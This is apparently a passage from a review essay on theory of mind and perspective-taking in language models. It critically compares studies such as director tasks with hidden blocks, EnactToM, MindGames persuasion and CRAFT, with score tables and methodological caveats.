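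The models could therefore compare the blocks and follow the instruction. But a model that always goes by its own view would pass both controls and fail the original scenes, as six of the seven did. The controls confirm that these six models used their own view, but they don't show why. The models may have ignored the director or interpreted the request as referring to the blocks visible to them.

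In the original scenes the right answer is always the middle-sized block, so a model that always chose it would have scored 12 out of 12. In the controls, Gemini switched to the largest or smallest block when the director could see it. It switched even when the partition was still standing, so it wasn't just avoiding the block next to the partition. Its score is therefore better evidence of filtering than a perfect result without the controls would be.

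When the director moved to Claude Opus 4.7's side of the table, the model correctly listed what the director could see in only seven scenes, compared with all 12 when there was no partition. It may have treated blocks beside a partition as hidden without working out the director's line of sight. This shortcut gives the right answer to prompt A in the original scenes, so a model can score well there without judging anyone's view.

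Zhang and colleagues also added a fourth block. Egocentric errors on prompt B stayed about as common, which they took as evidence against a memory or attention limit that worsens with more objects. But the test could hardly have shown such a limit, because six of the seven models already got every scene wrong in the three-block comparison runs. Prompt C left more room for a decline, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 10 correct moves to 5 on it, while Gemini 3.5 Flash stayed at 12.

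### Answering with and without reasoning

All these models answered without writing out their reasoning. Zhang and colleagues say in their abstract that reasoning rescued several models, but by reasoning they mean the two questions in prompt C. They did not rerun prompt B with the models free to reason before choosing.

*Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, a follow-up by some of the same researchers, tested models that did reason before answering. It has 160 scenes, each with three or four numbered blocks, and the hidden block is always the largest. Each model gave 800 answers to each prompt, five per scene.

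When the follow-up asked only for the move, GPT-5.5 chose the largest block the director could see in 92.9% of replies and the hidden block in 2.0%. In the earlier scenes, without reasoning, it had chosen the hidden block ten times out of 12 and had never been right. The two tasks were very similar, so the earlier failure does not seem to be a fixed property of the model.

Reasoning is the obvious explanation, but the follow-up also used digits instead of letters and colours, and its prompt stated that the director can see a block only if nothing stands between them. Running the same scenes with reasoning on and off would isolate its effect.

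Reasoning didn't make every model accurate. GPT-5.6 Luna, a cheaper model, was right in only 60.3% of replies, even though it chose the hidden block in just 4.8%. In another 32.1%, it chose the visible block with the largest number painted on it. It had apparently excluded the hidden block but misunderstood "largest". An accuracy score alone wouldn't distinguish this mistake from egocentrism.

### Asking about the director's view first

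In the earlier study, asking models what the director could see before asking for the move raised the share of correct moves from 12.0% to 59.3%. Gemini 3.5 Flash went from none correct to all 12, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5 each went from none to ten, and GPT-5.4 stayed at zero.

GPT-5.4's failure is less informative than it looks, because in nine of the twelve scenes it had no correct description of the director's view to use. It described the view correctly in ten scenes when that was the only question, but in only three when the question came before the move. Claude Opus 4.7 is a better example of a model that describes the view correctly but doesn't act on it, because it gave eight correct descriptions under prompt C and made only two correct moves.

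The follow-up found the opposite effect. Asking about the director's view first made most models more likely to choose the hidden block:

| Model | Hidden block chosen, move only | Hidden block chosen, view asked first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 2.0% | 13.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 3.6% | 91.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 4.8% | 82.1% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 6.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 37.3% | 78.3% |
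| Grok 4.6 | 3.0% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24.9% | 41.8% |
| Muse Glimmer-30B | 20.8% | 20.4% |

The strongest model tested, GPT-6 Astra, answered only with the extra question and chose the hidden block in two of 800 replies.

Most of the GPT models described the director's view correctly even when they chose the wrong block. GPT-5.6 Terra almost always avoids the hidden block when nobody asks about the director's view (middle column). The right-hand column alone would wrongly suggest that it can't use what it knows about that view.

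According to the follow-up, the question changes how a model understands the request after it. In surveys, people who first rate their relationship and then their life as a whole may leave the relationship out of the second answer, because they have already covered it. Similarly, a model that has just answered a question about the director's view may take "Which number will you move?" as a question about its own view.

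Several controls support this explanation:

- Replacing the visibility question with one about the number of blocks changed the share of hidden-block choices by at most 5.4 points in the five GPT models tested. Having to answer two questions was therefore not enough.
- Telling four models which blocks the director could see had a much smaller effect than asking them. The information itself was not the main cause.
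- When the final question was which block the director meant, asking about visibility first raised hidden-block choices by at most 3.6 points in the three GPT models tested in the main comparison.
- With the visibility question still in place, changing the final question to "Which number does the director want you to move?" reduced these choices by 12 to 76 points in six GPT models.

The written reasoning of Qwen3.8-27B shows that the same wrong choice can have different causes. Without the visibility question, the model chose the hidden block 199 times, and in 114 of these cases its reasoning treated the block as one the director could see. With the question, it chose the hidden block 334 times, and in 318 of these cases its reasoning treated the block as hidden from the director. So the model usually misjudged the director's view without the question, but with it usually judged the view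 correctly and chose the block anyway. A model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer, but this difference fits the other results.

The errors nearly disappeared when the prompt included a sentence saying that the director doesn't know about the unseen blocks and so can't be referring to them. Fewer than 1% of replies then described the director's view correctly but still chose the hidden block. Without that sentence, the director might plausibly have seen the hidden blocks earlier by walking round the table.

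Asking about visibility helped models that answered without reasoning and usually hurt models that reasoned. The two studies also used different wording and scenes, so they don't settle whether asking helps in general. Because asking can change a model's performance, researchers who ask the household agent about visibility would also need a matching run without the question.

### Are the models like children?

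Zhang and colleagues describe the models' errors as closer to children's than to adults'. They base this on the difference between two scores:

gap = (share correct on prompt A) − (share correct on prompt B).

The average gap was 0.59 for the models, compared with about 0.44 for adults, 0.59 for adolescents aged 14 to 17 and 0.72 for children aged seven to nine. When no study had published a group's gap, the researchers reconstructed it from accuracy on the closest available version of the task.

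The gap is a poor measure of how closely a model resembles adults, because a model that fails both prompts also has a small gap. Kimi K2.6 gave five correct descriptions and made no correct moves, yet its gap of 0.42 was the closest of any model to the adult figure. Gemini 3.0 Pro made no mistakes, and its gap of zero was the furthest from the adult figure.

Twelve scenes are also too few to detect small differences. One scene changes a model's gap by 0.08, more than half the distance between the adult and adolescent figures. A model with no correct moves in 12 scenes could have a true success rate as high as 26%, by the exact method used earlier for the household scores.

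The models took the hidden object in 78% of scenes, well above the rates for adults in the human experiments. But only the adults were free to think before they moved.

### The same shelf in pictures and in text

A model may fail a task with images because it misreads the picture. To separate this problem from perspective-taking, Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models*, gave four OpenAI models the same shelves as images and as text. Each was a 4 × 4 grid of objects. The model was asked for an object, such as the largest red book, and answered with a cell, such as C2.

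In the picture, cells that the director couldn't see into had a dark background. In the text, those cells were labelled "[BLOCKED]", and a typical entry gave the cell, the label and the object, such as a small blue book. The text also listed properties such as size, so the model only had to take the label into account, without having to recognise anything or judge where the director could see.

In half the comparison, no hidden object competed with the right one. In the other half, a blocked cell held a rival that fitted the description. Average accuracy fell from 95% to 42% in text when there was a hidden rival, and from 74% to 29% with images. The coefficients of the published statistical model give these estimates for each model:

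| Model | Text, no hidden rival | Text, hidden rival | Image, no hidden rival | Image, hidden rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 92% | 26% | 42% | 16% |
| GPT-4o | 73% | 24% | 47% | 16% |
| o4-mini | 95% | 59% | 89% | 41% |
| o3 | Over 99% | 64% | 93% | 54% |

Images made the task harder, especially for the two GPT-4o models. But o3 could read the text grid, find the object and name its cell almost perfectly. It still got about a third of the trials wrong when there was a hidden rival. Poor vision can't explain those errors, and misunderstanding the label probably doesn't either, because a model that took "[BLOCKED]" to mean almost any kind of obstruction would have avoided those cells.

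All four models could reason before submitting an answer. They worked in a ReAct loop with a tool for writing out thoughts, and o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models. Reasoning may explain why those two did better, but it didn't make their filtering reliable.

Prunty and colleagues call the hidden-rival trials a test of Level 2 perspective-taking because the model has to suppress its own view. But filtering out what a partner cannot see requires only Level 1, so the results show a more basic weakness in the models than the label implies.

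### Left, right and the space in between

Other trials do require Level 2. If the director stands opposite and asks for the "rightmost" book "from my point of view", the model has to choose the one furthest to its own left. When the director says "from your point of view", it doesn't have to swap the sides. "Topmost" means the same from both positions. The table gives accuracy when no hidden rival was present:

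| Model | Top or bottom, director's view | Left or right, model's view | Left or right, director's view |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 63% | 53% | 1% |
| GPT-4o | 62% | 57% | 29% |
| o4-mini | 94% | 95% | 19% |
| o3 | 97% | 97% | 97% |

The model o3 reversed left and right almost perfectly but often failed to exclude a hidden rival object. When a trial required both, its accuracy was only about 25%.

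Even the perfect-looking reversals may come from a rule, because the director always stands directly opposite and swapping left and right is enough. To test other angles, Prunty and colleagues used pictures of a room from above, with a person facing in any direction and a symbol such as a 6 or a 9 on the floor. Asked what symbol the person saw, o3 was right 60% of the time when the person's view was close to its own and 72% when it was nearly opposite, but only 33% to 37% in between. A rule for turning a 6 into a 9 works at the two ends of this range but not in the middle.

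Some of the errors at intermediate angles may come from misreading which way the person faced. The models struggled even when asked only that, although the researchers had drawn an arrow to show the direction. On the easier question of whether the person could see the symbol at all, o3 scored 75% to 79% at every angle, while o4-mini dropped from 99% to about 82% at intermediate angles.

A larger test suggests that models have difficulty combining theory of mind with spatial rotation. *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 models on how a string of characters looked to someone who saw it turned by 180 degrees. Most scored below chance, and about three-quarters of the errors described the string as seen from the model's own side. Yet models did well when given only theory-of-mind questions, and better than chance when asked only to rotate the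 characters.

### How the household agent could still be perfect

None of these tasks includes a place that only the director can see, so they bear on only half of the household claim, the half that says filtering is flawless. They differ from the household scene in several ways at once:

| Test | Input | What shows the director's view | Reasoning | Fit of the hidden object | Correct choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
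| Household, Perspective Taking | Text | Unclear, but the prompt says the director knows only what he sees | Yes | Equal | 5 of 5 |
| Zhang and colleagues, prompt B | Image | The picture | No | Better | 12.0% |
| Follow-up, move only | Image | The picture and a rule about seeing | Yes | Better | 36% to 93% for six GPT models |
| Prunty and colleagues, text | Text | A label on each blocked cell | Yes | Equal or better | 42%, or 64% for o3 |

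Text input, reasoning and a clear statement of what is hidden may each help explain the household score, but none can be the whole explanation, because o3 had all three on the text grid, which labelled every blocked cell, and still made many errors. The household also had far fewer objects than a grid of 16 cells.

The instruction about the director's knowledge is a more promising explanation, because the follow-up found that a similar sentence removed most of the errors in several models. But Patania and colleagues gave their agent the same instruction in Distractor, where it didn't prevent the errors.

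It probably also matters that the hidden block fits the request more closely in the image tasks. In the trials by Prunty and colleagues, o3 was right 72% of the time when the request had no size or position word, so that a hidden rival fitted equally well, and 54% when it had a size word. o4-mini scored 60% and 51%. The two GPT-4o models did better with a size word, so a closer-fitting hidden block doesn't make every model more egocentric.

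There may also be little to explain, because the household score comes from a single arrangement. Suppose its agent, the smaller o3-mini, filtered correctly 72% of the time, as o3 did when the rival fitted equally well. If o3-mini got each arrangement either always right or always wrong, a test with one arrangement would produce a perfect score 72% of the time, however often the researchers repeated it. If the runs were independent instead, five correct choices in a row would still occur about 19% of the time.

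Annese and colleagues could test this by moving the objects around and sometimes making the hidden one the better match. For example, the director might ask for "the large tie" when only the agent can see the largest tie, but both can see another large one. Correct choices across many such arrangements would be much stronger evidence that the agent filters flawlessly.

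## Interactive tasks: acting on what another agent knows

A model that can say what a partner knows may still not use that knowledge when it acts. van Duijn and colleagues conclude that models match people on static tests of theory of mind, but that the connection between the beliefs they represent and the actions they plan is brittle. An agent may misjudge what its partner knows, fail to account for something it can't see, act without asking or searching, or work out the right action and then take a different one. Four recent tests help distinguish these failures.

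### A household with private facts

In *EnactToM*, Juneja, Lu and colleagues (2026) created 300 tasks in a simulated 3D household, where a team of agents, usually three, has to move objects and open or close furniture. Each agent can enter only some of the rooms and send only a few messages, and in 57% of tasks it can message only certain partners. All agents get the same task description, and each also gets private facts, such as where an object belongs, but no advice about whom to tell.

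In one task, a picture frame has to go on a particular kitchen cabinet. Agent A knows which cabinet but can't enter the kitchen. Agent B knows that the frame is in a closet but can't enter the closet. Agent C knows neither fact but can enter both. Agent A should tell a partner about the cabinet straight away.

In the run that Juneja and colleagues describe, Agent A spent 15 turns on other jobs first. Agent B guessed a cabinet and sent Agent C there with the frame. By the time Agent A named the right cabinet, the run was nearly over.

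Juneja and colleagues blame Agent A for withholding the fact. But Agent B also guessed when it could have asked, as the household agent did with the two shirts in Near and Far. The agents knew that the frame belonged on some cabinet, so neither mistake came from failing to imagine something unseen. The listener in Distractor, by contrast, has to suppose that there is a tie nobody has told it about.

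### Separate scores for acting and answering

Juneja and colleagues write each goal in PDDL, the notation also used for the household experiment, and add an operator *K* for knowledge. If *φ* is the fact that the bowl is on the table, *K*ₐ(*φ*) means that agent *a* knows this, either from seeing it or from a message. *K*ₐ(*K*ᵦ(*φ*)) means that *a* knows that *b* knows it.

The physical part of the goal determines whether the team completed the task. At the end, the agents answer questions drawn from the knowledge part, such as what state a partner thinks the fridge is in. Each run therefore gets separate scores for acting and answering.

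The researchers first ran every task with all the private facts revealed to everyone, and kept only the tasks that agents could then complete. In the real test, teams had twice as many turns and messages as in this trial. A program wrote two sets of tasks, standard and hard, using examples that were mostly tasks current models had failed (80% for the standard set and 90% for the hard set).

The table shows average success over three runs of each task. Some runs are missing for the last three models, and the researchers counted those as failures.

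| Model | Standard: task completed | Standard: questions right | Hard: task completed | Hard: questions right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
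| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |

On the hard set, the models answered 45% of the questions correctly on average but completed only 5% of the tasks. Juneja and colleagues conclude that models can often report what a partner knows but cannot reliably act on it. They emphasise that no model completed any hard task in all three runs, but this adds little information beyond the averages, because a team with a 6.7% chance of success per run would succeed in all three only about 3 times in 10,000.

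The standard set gives much less support for a gap. The average scores for acting and answering are both about 19% there, and both Gemini models did better at acting than at answering. All seven models answered more questions correctly on the hard set than on the standard set. Harder tasks shouldn't make models better at tracking beliefs, so the questions in the hard set were probably easier, which would exaggerate the gap on that set.

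The two scores also measure different things. Completing a task usually takes several agents. If three agents each do their part 40% of the time, independently of one another, the team succeeds only 6.4% of the time (0.4³). The questions come at the end, when an agent has seen more than it had when it chose its actions. Some questions are also easy to guess because they have only two possible answers, such as whether a fridge is open or closed.

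None of the four tests in this section includes a GPT-6 model. In the image version of the director task, GPT-6 Astra almost never chose the hidden block, so newer agents may do considerably better on these tests too.

### What went wrong in failed runs

Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failed runs and attributed 37 to breakdowns in handling who knew what. In seven, an agent held back a fact that a partner needed. In eight, an agent acted without making sure the right partner knew about the action, and in four it wasted scarce messages. The remaining 18 presumably involved agents that ignored a partner's limits or mishandled a private goal, the other two patterns the researchers describe.

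In one of the wasted-message cases, an agent clearly failed to act on what it knew. It knew which table a glass belonged on and could write to only one partner. It tried to tell someone else, and the program replied with the name of the partner the agent could reach. The agent then wrote to that partner about a chest of drawers and never mentioned the table.

Other cases are weaker evidence of poor theory of mind. In one, an agent opened a fridge and didn't tell its partners. But the score for acting depends only on the physical result, so its silence alone can't have made the team fail. In another, an agent closed a fridge that the team needed open, but it was following its instructions, which gave it a private goal of having the fridge closed.

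A third agent twice asked a partner to put a bowl in a kitchen that the partner couldn't enter. Juneja and colleagues say the agent overlooked available information, but they also list room restrictions among the private facts. If the agent didn't know about the restriction, its mistake was not asking.

Most of the errors are therefore about what to tell, whom to ask and how to use the answer. It is less clear whether the agents misjudged what their partners knew, because nobody asked them about this when they acted. Asking during the run would help, and a matching run without the questions would help check whether asking changed the agents' behaviour.

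### Changing beliefs when nothing is hidden

A simpler test can show whether models are able to plan around beliefs at all. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) gave models a list of beliefs to produce in other characters. The models could do this only by moving people and objects between rooms or changing the objects. They knew everything about the scene and had nobody to ask.

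For example, the goal might be for Olivia to end up in the cafeteria believing that a laptop is in the break room when it is really in reception. The solution is to bring Olivia and the laptop to the break room, send her to the cafeteria, and then move the laptop to reception. The model plays the role of Anne in the Sally-Anne test, who moves an object while Sally is away.

False beliefs were involved in 440 of the 600 tasks. For each task, the models also answered questions about a finished story in which the characters already had the required beliefs, and passed only if every answer was right. These are the results for false beliefs, calculated from the published counts:

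| | Passed by acting | Passed by answering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| People | 54.8% | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |

The two Claude models and Gemini could usually say what each character would believe but often failed to act in ways that produced those beliefs.

The difficulty of planning several steps is probably only part of the problem. Having to act reduced Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success by about a third when all the beliefs were true, and by almost seven-eighths when some were false. Part of that difference may be because false beliefs take more steps to arrange.

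GPT-5 did not have this weakness, and its answers did not reliably predict its actions. It acted successfully in 82% of the tasks where it had answered every question correctly and in 73% of those where it had not, so a test of its answers alone would have missed much of its ability to act.

GPT-5's lead over people is harder to interpret because the models worked with text, while the 40 human participants dragged pictures around a screen. People had done unexpectedly badly with a similar text version. When all the beliefs were true, people scored 89% and GPT-5 scored 88%.

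Slater and colleagues also say that GPT-5 was more sensitive than people to the setting, such as a hotel or a hospital. For false beliefs, its success rate varied by about four percentage points between settings. With 88 tasks in each setting, that variation could be due to chance.

A model could solve many of these tasks by following a fixed recipe of showing each character what they should believe, sending them away, and then changing the facts. The characters always obey and notice everything that happens in their room. Even so, GPT-5's results count against any general claim that models can't act on what others believe. The results don't show whether GPT-5 can reason about hidden content, because nothing was hidden from it.

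### Asking before telling

Models do much worse when they first have to find out what the other agent knows. Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Have a Planning Theory of Mind?*, tested this with MindGames, a game in which a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as AI safety, the speed of AI development and public trust in AI.

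That makes nine facts. The persuader knows all of them and the target is missing four. At first the target prefers a proposal that the persuader doesn't want, and if it knew all nine facts it would choose a different one that the persuader doesn't want either. The persuader therefore has to reveal two particular facts and withhold others. In one version the persuader can see what the target knows and values, and in the other it has to ask.

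The target in this study was a program that answered questions truthfully but never volunteered information, and always chose the best proposal given its values and the information it had.

A persuader who reveals *n* facts at random, possibly with repeats, succeeds with probability

(7/9)ⁿ × [1 − 2(6/7)ⁿ + (5/7)ⁿ].

The first part is the chance of avoiding the two facts that would spoil the plan. The part in brackets is the chance that both necessary facts come up if those two are avoided. The result is highest at *n* = 6, at 7.5%.

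The table includes o3, which some of the same researchers later tested and compared with the same human results in *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026).

| Persuader | Target's knowledge and values shown | Target's knowledge and values hidden |
|---|---|---|
| People | 22% | 29% |
| o1-preview | 78% | 10% or 18% |
| o3 | 65% | 6% |

Moore and colleagues report two comparisons that imply different scores for o1-preview when the target's knowledge and values were hidden. People scored 11 percentage points higher than o1-preview in this condition, which implies that o1-preview scored 18%. But o1-preview gained 68 points when the knowledge and values were shown, which implies that it scored 10% when they were hidden.

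When told what the target knew and valued, both models were far better than people at working out what to reveal. o1-preview's main problem was that it didn't ask for this information. People asked about everything the target knew and valued in about 40% of games, compared with at most 23% for the models in the 2025 study. In its first message, o1-preview revealed an average of 2.3 facts, while people revealed 0.5.

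The later model, o3, asked more questions but still revealed too much. When the target's knowledge and values were hidden, it asked an average of 4.7 questions per game and revealed 5.3 facts, while people asked 6.1 questions and revealed 2.5 facts. In one published conversation, o3 sent three messages praising a proposal for speeding up AI development and raising public trust before it asked what the target valued. The target answered that it disliked both, but o3 kept arguing for faster progress in its next message.

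The 2026 study also used people instead of the program as targets. When the targets role-played someone with assigned values, o3 persuaded 51% of them without seeing what they knew or valued, compared with 34% for human persuaders. When they acted on their own values, the figures were 43% and 37%. Neither difference was statistically significant, but o3 was clearly not failing as it had with the program.

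But o3 had not become better at asking questions; it asked only 0.4 on average in the role-play games. Moore and colleagues calculated that, given the same facts, the program would have accepted o3's proposal in only 2% of those games. They suggest that people volunteered information and responded to arguments that the program would have ignored.

A cooperative partner can therefore hide a model's failure to ask questions. The household director is more like the program, because it answers questions but often makes requests without the detail the listener needs.

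### When the message leaves something out

An agent can also work out what a partner needs to know and then fail to say it. The building game in *CRAFT* (Nath, VanderHoeven and Krishnaswamy, 2026) can reveal this failure. Three directors each see one side of a target structure made of coloured blocks, while a builder sees only what is on the board so far. On each turn, some of the directors write private notes and then a public message, and the builder places a block, removes one or asks for clarification.

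A director might correctly write in its notes that a large blue block is missing and covers two squares of the bottom layer, but then send only the message "put a blue block in the corner". Here the director reasoned correctly but failed to act on its reasoning. If the game recorded only the message, researchers could not distinguish this failure from a misreading of the structure.

Nath and colleagues define this kind of failure, but their average scores don't show how often it happens. They grade notes and messages on different questions, so a lower score for messages doesn't mean information was lost between the two.

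The closest example in the results involves Gemini-3-Flash. Its directors often identified the right block and position, but the builder couldn't tell where the other end of a large block should go. The directors may not have known either, because a large block looks like a small one from its end.

The study's main finding is that better individual reasoning and messages did not produce better teamwork. On scales from 0 to 1, seven proprietary models averaged higher than eight open-weight models for their notes (0.83 against 0.66) and messages (0.64 against 0.50). But the proprietary models' groups made less progress on the structure (0.39 against 0.53), though the best group used a proprietary model, Gemini-3-Flash.

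Nath and colleagues think that directors who used their own view more found more mistakes to correct. Several directors might then ask the builder to remove different blocks, but the builder could take only one action per turn. Across the 15 models, the number of unnecessary removals accounted for 61% of the variation in progress.

A simpler explanation is possible, because the builder also received up to five moves that a program had already checked would bring it closer to the target. A builder that ignored the directors and picked from this list would make progress, so a vague message might do less harm than a precise but mistaken one. Running the game with blank messages would show how much the directors contribute. The grades are also uncertain, because GPT-4o-mini assigned them and no person checked them.

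### What helps, and what nobody has measured here

The clearest evidence about remedies comes from four changes that Moore and colleagues made to the hidden version of MindGames. The most relevant results for o1-preview, from 20 games with each change and 200 with none, are:

| Change | Success |
|---|---|
| None | About 20% |
| A hint that it may want to ask about the target's preferences | No improvement, according to the researchers |
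| A complete successful game as an example | 60% |
| An explicit choice on each turn between asking and revealing | 80% |

With so few games, the exact method used earlier gives wide ranges, 36% to 81% for the example and 56% to 94% for the explicit choice. Both probably helped, but it isn't clear which helped more. DeepSeek-R1 improved only with the explicit choice.

Models without built-in reasoning also asked more questions after these changes, in some cases in every game, but they didn't persuade the target more often because they couldn't use the answers.

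The MindGames example, which came from the same game and showed the model which kinds of question to ask, was successful, but in the household study, examples derived from a planner barely changed the agent's choices. Those examples came from other scenes, and half of the sets contained no questions.

An explicit choice may not help every agent either. The household agent always had an action for asking but never used it in Near.

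Advice about coordination can also raise scores. When Juneja and colleagues relaxed their rule against including such advice in private facts, the success rate rose from 26.7% to 43.5%. They attribute the increase to agents following the advice instead of working out what their partners knew.

Annese and colleagues suggested giving the household agent an explicit record of what might be in each unseen place. None of the five studies in this section tested a record that an agent builds and updates itself. The closest comparison is the version of MindGames that showed the persuader what the target knew and valued, which raised o3's success from 6% to 65%. That suggests how much an accurate record might help, but the agent would still have to ask questions to fill it in.

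None of the five studies compared prompts with and without a mention of unexplored places. In EnactToM, agents learn from their private facts that they can't enter some rooms, but they still fail to ask about or pass on what matters there. So mentioning unseen places may not be enough in complicated tasks, though it could still help in a simple scene such as Distractor.

The effect of penalizing agents for asking questions is also unmeasured. Every EnactToM task limits messages, so there is no comparison without a limit. A penalty might stop the household agent from asking unnecessary questions, but it could also worsen the more serious errors of asking too little or too late, which o1-preview in MindGames and the household agent in Far already made. In the earlier calculation, a larger penalty per question makes asking worthwhile less often. Penalizing wrong choices would give these agents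 a reason to ask first.
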